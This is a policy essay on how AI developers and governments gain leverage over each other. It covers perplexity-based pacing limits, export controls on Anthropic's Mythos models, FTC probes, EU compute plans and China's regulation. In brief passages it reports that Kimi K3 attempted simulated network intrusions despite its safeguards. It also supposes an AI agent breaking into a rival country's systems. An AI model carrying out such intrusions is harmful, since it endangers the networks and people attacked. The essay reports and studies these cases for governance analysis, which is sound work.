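The threat that companies might leave is an example of the business influence over government that the political scientist Charles Lindblom described in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, businesses decide how much to invest and whom to hire. Governments can forbid some of these decisions but can't order a company to expand, so they have to offer conditions that make expansion attractive. Because officials know that voters punish them for a weak economy, they may drop a policy they expect to reduce investment, even if no company has complained.

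Lindblom's argument depends on officials believing that companies will react badly, whether or not they would. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that developers could not escape the bill by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state. Escaping it would have meant giving up Californian customers as well as offices, which made the threat less credible. The threat may still have worried a governor whose state collects a lot of tax from the industry.

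The national economy has also come to depend on AI investment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. The real dependence was smaller, because companies imported much of the equipment and might otherwise have invested in something else. Still, a president who slowed AI development would take a considerable economic risk.

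The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies have the most influence over technical questions that voters ignore, because politicians rely on the companies' expertise and voters don't punish them for agreeing with it. Companies lose influence once a subject becomes prominent, because politicians then have to consider public opinion. By this reasoning, AI developers should have more influence over how to define a "frontier model" than over whether to have AI safety rules at all, which voters now care about.

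Governments also depend on the AI products they buy from developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. The companies presumably set prices this low so that agencies would get used to the products and find them difficult to give up.

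Government agencies can replace one AI developer more easily than they can do without all of them. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI announced within hours that it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. But some models have no close substitute for a while. Axios reported in April that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, the agency's parent department, had declared the company a security risk.

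### Who chooses the yardstick

Developers used private information most directly in late November 2026, when they began arguing publicly about how to measure the progress they might agree to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and better models have lower values of both. If a model gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options.

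Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These are losses, since perplexity cannot be lower than 1. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models, but did not suggest where to set the first limit.

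Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the broader case a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with his own company's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining has taught it to predict text but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

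| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Developers could also keep discovering better pretraining methods and use them all as soon as the limit was lifted. He would instead measure finished models' capabilities, test whether they can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

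Outsiders could see the problem but lacked the data to measure it. Before Kaplan replied, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) had objected that perplexity misses everything after pretraining, and Pachocki had admitted as much himself. Measuring the gap required the losses of particular closed models, which only their developers had, because companies sell finished models and generally keep the pretrained versions to themselves. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* therefore used models that anyone can download. Among those, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the overall trend, so a limit on perplexity might at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether that result applied to closed models.

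Even the published figures do not show which company is ahead, because each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI had admitted to using only a small amount of test text.

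A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

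Most of this secrecy is avoidable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for every developer. A government institute could keep the test text secret, so that nobody could train on it, and watch each company run its pretrained model on the test. The institute would need legal access, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has, but it would not need to understand the model's inner workings.

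Competition also led the companies to disclose some of the facts. OpenAI published its figures, somewhat to its own disadvantage, commentators called on Anthropic to do the same, and Anthropic did so 12 days after OpenAI. The economic theory of unraveling predicts roughly this when a company's silence looks bad. Less encouragingly, the two companies chose what to publish and when, and governments had no part in the exchange.

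According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The California and New York laws already in force cover only models trained with more than that. If Anthropic's figure includes all the training those laws count, many of its new models may fall outside them. Legislators had chosen a measure that only developers could calculate accurately, and outside estimates had been too high.

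### The Closing Window

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrict AI development enough if they come to see further development as unacceptably dangerous. Companies' influence might matter more if governments can't step in later. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model may take only a few. The argument is that governments could therefore ban training above a certain amount of computation, put all large groups of chips in monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Rival countries would inspect each other. Once someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, however, governments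 would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, and nobody could prove that every copy of the model was gone.

Barnett lists 15 ways this plan could fail and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Six are difficult, among them society's dependence on AI. Four are reversible, including AI companies' political influence. If he is right, lobbying does permanent damage mainly when it delays governments long enough for one of the five nearly irreversible changes to happen.

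Training a model does differ from running one, but how long governments will be able to detect training is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, and governments can't find groups of 10 chips. Better methods would make the model trainable on 10 chips in about 6.3 years at the slower rate, or about 20 months at the faster rate. Both calculations assume that progress continues at the same pace, which nobody can guarantee.

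Whether a government can verify that a model has been deleted depends on how much certainty it wants. A court could order a company to delete a model and punish executives who kept a copy. That would not satisfy a rival country that feared a secret copy, but it might be enough to stop most commercial use. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept much less certainty. Governments could therefore keep considerable power over AI companies after losing the near-certain control he describes. Near-certainty matters most if a single hidden copy could cause a catastrophe.

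Barnett also argues that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. The same argument would have supported early action in any recent year and always will, which makes it hard to test. It is most persuasive for measures that would do little harm if the government were wrong about the danger, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities.

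One of Barnett's recommendations could strengthen the companies. He wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing from large data centres, which are easier to monitor. Small developers would then depend even more on a few cloud companies, some of which, such as Google, also train frontier models. Governments might find these cloud companies harder to oppose.

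### What the state can still do to a company

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used existing consumer protection law to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of that law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

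The FTC can ask a court to enforce such demands, which makes them much stronger than the letters members of Congress had been sending. If a developer told customers that its safeguards worked when internal documents showed otherwise, the FTC could treat that as deception without deciding how dangerous the model was. The FTC would have more trouble acting on a danger the company had never discussed in public. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

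The government's dispute with Anthropic also shows the state's power over companies, and some limits to that power. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' dealings with it. The government had previously used such labels against foreign companies.

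But the government needed Anthropic too. It gave the Pentagon six months to stop using the company's models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the president's order. Officials had earlier threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that they were calling the company both a security risk and essential to national security.

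Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public position. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The company kept growing, and by September the Campaign Legal Center put its value at close to $1 trillion. Losing federal customers evidently did not cripple Anthropic, which sells mostly to private ones. The export control directive of June was far more disruptive because it cut off everyone's access to the company's newest models.

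### The executive gains on the legislature

It is also unclear from these events who counts as "the state". Trump, Hegseth and the Commerce Department took the strongest measures against Anthropic, and Congress voted on none of them. The FTC is nominally independent, but now that presidents can fire the heads of most such agencies, an investigation of an AI company could depend partly on the company's standing with the White House. There is no public evidence that it did in this case, and the FTC has also investigated OpenAI, which has had better relations with the administration.

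POGO cites a count of at least 99 bills related to AI in the current Congress. While those bills are pending, officials and companies settle important questions by contract and negotiation, such as how far the military may use AI to monitor Americans. Existing surveillance law sets some limits, but the February dispute was about whether a company could add more through its terms of service. Anthropic's terms may have protected the public, but voters can't amend them, and another supplier can offer different ones.

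The administration has also discouraged state legislatures from acting on AI. *Nobody is governing AI* (Snow, 2026) describes how the White House wrote to Utah legislators and in effect ended a bill that would have required AI companies to publish their safety plans. In Florida, the governor wanted an AI law but could not get one passed after the White House opposed state-level rules. Both states are Republican, so the conflict was not simply between parties. The Utah bill's sponsor intends to try again, and some Republican state legislators have asked the White House not to obstruct the states.

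Companies can also gain from this arrangement. Persuading one administration is probably easier than persuading 50 state legislatures, and a company can abandon a voluntary agreement with a president more easily than it can escape a law. But a company that relies on the president's goodwill can lose it, as Anthropic did, and has fewer legal protections than it would under a statute with clear duties and a right of appeal. The executive seems to have gained power over the legislature and individual companies, while AI companies as a group still face few binding federal rules.

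Legislatures and courts still have influence. California and New York passed their laws despite federal opposition, and the San Francisco judge stopped the president's measures within a month of their announcement, at least temporarily. Nick Caputo, a law scholar at Johns Hopkins University, suggests in a note to Broughel's essay that Congress, courts and the public could use AI themselves to examine agencies' decisions. Broughel doubts this would reveal much, because the reasons an agency publishes may not be the ones it acted on. Although an AI system could find a contradiction in a thousand pages of published documents, it could not examine a framework that the White House refuses to release.

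## Power between countries

Foreign governments usually have even less access than Congress to what American officials know about frontier models. A government that hosts no leading developer knows less about a model than the company that trained it, and may also know less than the company's home government, which can test the model using classified information. The home government can also order the company to cut off customers abroad.

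In June 2026 the European Commission lacked information about both Mythos 5 and the US export control directive that took it offline. The EU's cybersecurity agency had not yet been able to test the model, and the US government did not publish its reasons for the directive. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, so it couldn't have fully explained those reasons.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries.

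### Europe's wait for Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted Anthropic's Mythos model because it could find security flaws before attackers did. Anthropic had given the first version, Mythos Preview, to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | ENISA's position |
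|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | No access |
| Early June | Selected partners receive Mythos 5 | Anthropic promises access |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the US directive | Still no access |
| 26 June | Washington lets approved American institutions use Mythos 5 again | Still no access |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users abroad | Still no access to Mythos 5 |
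| 10 September | The Commission announces that ENISA has Mythos 5 | Testing it, but without the newer Mythos 5.1 |

Reports differ on what ENISA lost in June. Constantin's article says the agency "was cut off", while Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), which carries news agency reports, says Anthropic had promised access three months before September. ENISA probably lost access it had been promised but not yet given.

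Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the delay from when selected partners received Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiations, going back to Mythos Preview. By the longer count, ENISA waited 156 days. The American government caused only part of that delay, because 66 of those days passed before the US directive, and after Washington lifted its restrictions, Anthropic and the EU still had to agree on how far ENISA could use the model.

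European officials reacted to the directive within days. News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 14 June the Commission said it was examining the practical consequences for European users and warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the next day that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that she also called for faster action to reduce dependence on foreign technology. President Emmanuel Macron of France said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

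Better information would not have helped the Commission much that weekend. Even if it had seen the American evidence and found it weak, it could not have made Anthropic disobey an American order. Europe's lack of power also limited what it knew, because ENISA could not study Mythos 5 until both Anthropic and the US government allowed it.

Britain got access much earlier. UK AISI was testing Mythos Preview by April, when the model became the first to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network, according to the institute's December post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. UK AISI also helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. British officials had no legal right to this access, but they had a testing team whose findings Anthropic could use.

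The EU had stronger legal powers, but they did not entitle ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, to use a model to look for flaws in European networks. The EU AI Office's right to examine models, which only became enforceable in August, is meant for checking whether developers comply with the AI Act.

Britain got access earlier, but that access was no more secure. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June withdrawal affected British users along with everyone else, and by late September there were reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

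### The dilemma for producer governments

*Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper published in August 2026 by two authors at the University of Surrey, treats the June directive as a warning to every country without a frontier developer. It calls the United States and China "producer states" and all others "dependent states".

The United States had been extending its export controls on AI for years. From October 2022 they covered advanced chips bound for China. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models and sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential treatment for 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025 but kept the underlying legal powers. According to legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, June 2026 was the first time the government had used export controls to stop access to a running model.

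Woodward and Rogoyski think this dependence is worse than ordinary reliance on a foreign supplier. A government can withdraw a model within days, faster than customers can buy a replacement, and then restore it only to countries that accept its conditions. Attackers can keep using downloaded models or ordinary accounts opened under false pretences, so an ally could lose its best defensive tool while its enemies lose very little.

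Governments of countries that build frontier models face a dilemma because the same ability makes a model both dangerous and useful. A model that finds unknown software flaws can help a hospital fix its systems or help a criminal break into them. If Washington shares such a model widely, the model may leak or reach the wrong people. If Washington withholds it, allies can't use it to defend their systems and have more reason to look for other suppliers.

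Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The comparison explains why friendly countries duplicate each other's technology, but it also suggests that doing so with AI would be hard. Galileo began offering services only in 2016, and a navigation satellite stays useful for years. A European copy of today's best AI model would be out of date long before such a lengthy project finished.

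They recommend that producer governments publish their criteria for restricting a model and set up schemes that let allied cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders keep access when others lose it. They also recommend that dependent governments negotiate for advance consultation. The proposals are sensible, but the first two require the stronger government to limit its own discretion. The White House would not publish even its voluntary testing framework, so it seems unlikely to publish binding criteria for export controls soon.

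The directive could also be an exception. Officials relaxed it within weeks, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to lobby against another one. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that they are generalising from a single case, but argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

### Regulation and market size

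The EU's main advantage is its market. The Commission can fine developers or bar their models. Companies often find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate European product, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford described in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The market can also narrow Europe's knowledge gap, because a developer that wants European customers has to give the AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk.

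The EU's large market gives it less leverage when a company can leave Europe out. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new Llama model that handled both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. The EU also can't easily gain access to a model by threatening to ban it, and its fines can't make an American company break American export law. Smaller countries have the same problems and lack the EU's large market.

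### Computing capacity and its cost

The EU also wants more computing power of its own. Its InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and originally included four or five "gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. In November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders that Europe now planned seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. She said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion.

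Seven gigafactories of the original size would have about 700,000 chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single American site, already has about 550,000, and the company plans to expand it to a million. Later that month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030, as EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*. Countries other than the United States and China had only about 10 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025.

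The plan has some chance of success. Woodward and Rogoyski describe 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, so a single gigafactory could perhaps have trained a competitive model this year. But Europe would also need researchers with experience of frontier training, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. Better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined government can always build a model as good as the previous year's frontier models. Such a model is useful but still behind the current frontier.

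Critics are partly right that national data centres would only move Europe's dependence from American models to American hardware, because Europe would still import most of the chips. But a hardware cutoff would take effect more slowly. An export order can cut Europe off overnight from a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, whereas chips already installed in Germany would normally keep working. Europe would have trouble replacing them, but it would have years to prepare.

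Most countries can't afford frontier training at all. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate what they could buy instead:

- tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for computers that can run existing models for the government and critical infrastructure
- less than $10 million to adapt an open model to a national language or a particular field
- tens of millions of dollars a year for independent testing and skilled staff

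Testing seems to be the best value for a government whose main problem is a lack of information. Britain's early access to Mythos Preview suggests that good testers can also help a government get information it has no legal right to demand.

### Open models, shared testing and bargaining

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, reduce both gaps. A government with enough computers can test such a model without asking its developer, and foreign governments can't switch off a copy it already has.

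The best open models are good enough to be a serious fallback. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the results compare the models' maximum abilities rather than the products customers can buy.

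Kimi K3 would be an expensive fallback, because Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from releasing later models, and in July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough computers to run them. A stored copy becomes outdated, so governments would need to replace it regularly.

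They also recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states. ENISA, for example, already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, when it received Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI's models gave ENISA an alternative if Anthropic refused access, but a single American order could take away both companies' products. A Chinese supplier would reduce that risk but raise other concerns, including espionage.

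Small countries can save money by testing models together. The EU AI Office in effect already does this. Its safety unit works on behalf of 27 countries and has legal powers that no small country could easily enforce alone. Joint testing is harder when a developer or an intelligence agency has shared information on condition that nobody passes it on. A joint institute would work best if it negotiated access for all its members from the start.

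Some governments can also bargain with things the producers need. The Dutch company ASML has most of the world market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. A threat to restrict those machines would get attention in Washington, but carrying it out would not affect chips already in American data centres for some time, and it would hurt a major European company. The United Arab Emirates instead secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. It gained this access to technology partly by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

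### China's government and its developers

China hosts several leading developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and its government has clearer rights to information about public AI services than the US federal government does. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled that data and how the algorithm works.

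Officials have used these powers. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times reported that regulators were testing companies' models. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said that a special team had come to its office to carry out the audit. The company failed at first and took months to pass.

However, much of this testing concerns what a model says about politics. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires companies to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". A model could pass those tests and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in China, leaving much the same gap for internal deployment as Western laws do.

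Chinese officials can get around gaps in one set of rules more easily than American officials can. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work, and courts rarely block the government. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company that had expected to raise at least $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. China is therefore a strong counterexample to the idea that technical expertise alone gives companies power over the state. China's example is weaker evidence that the state understands frontier models well, because Chinese regulators publish little about what they find.

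### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The governments of the United States and China, the two producers of frontier AI, have begun to talk to each other about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* quotes both). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human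 control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

This adds a little to what the two countries had already said. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, but without a text nobody can tell what counts as involvement. Neither government has announced a way to check on the other.

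The incident channel could matter more in practice. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's systems, a quick explanation might keep officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. This might make other countries safer too, but they would have no automatic right to hear what the two governments told each other. The gap between dependent governments and producer governments could therefore grow even if the channel worked well.

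### The UN panel and poorer countries

The United Nations has tried to give every government the same basic evidence. In 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and other experts, whose *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* came out on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments’ ability to adapt" (United Nations, 2026).

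The panel describes the same evidence dilemma as Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*. It also finds that government experts mostly receive the test results developers choose to share, but it cites Bengio's earlier report for that finding, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

The panel gives stronger evidence that measurement lags behind AI than that government does. It lists familiar problems with tests, which make it hard for anyone, including developers, to keep track of AI. These problems don't show how quickly legislatures could act with better measurements, and the panel accepts that evidence on whether existing governance tools work "remains thin".

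According to UN trade and development figures that the panel cites, 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in major discussions about AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments in richer countries also lack enough technical staff, so poorer countries can't close the gap just by copying them.

A shared report helps ministries that cannot afford their own review of the science. It can also make officials less dependent on briefings from companies or foreign governments. But the panel cannot demand developers' private test results, and its mandate excludes military AI. It can therefore narrow the gap in public knowledge between rich and poor countries much more than the gap between governments and developers.

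Some of its information also goes out of date quickly. The report gives 45 percent as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, but by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools. The panel plans shorter briefs between its main reports, which should help keep its information current.

The panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy, but it suggests that countries may build capacity with the help of national and regional safety institutes, temporary postings for regulators, and shared funding, including a Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed. By testing models, poorer countries could learn things that developers don't know. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and a safeguard designed around American banking may miss a scam that uses East African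 mobile money. A small team in Nairobi could look for such failures in Swahili with an ordinary customer account.
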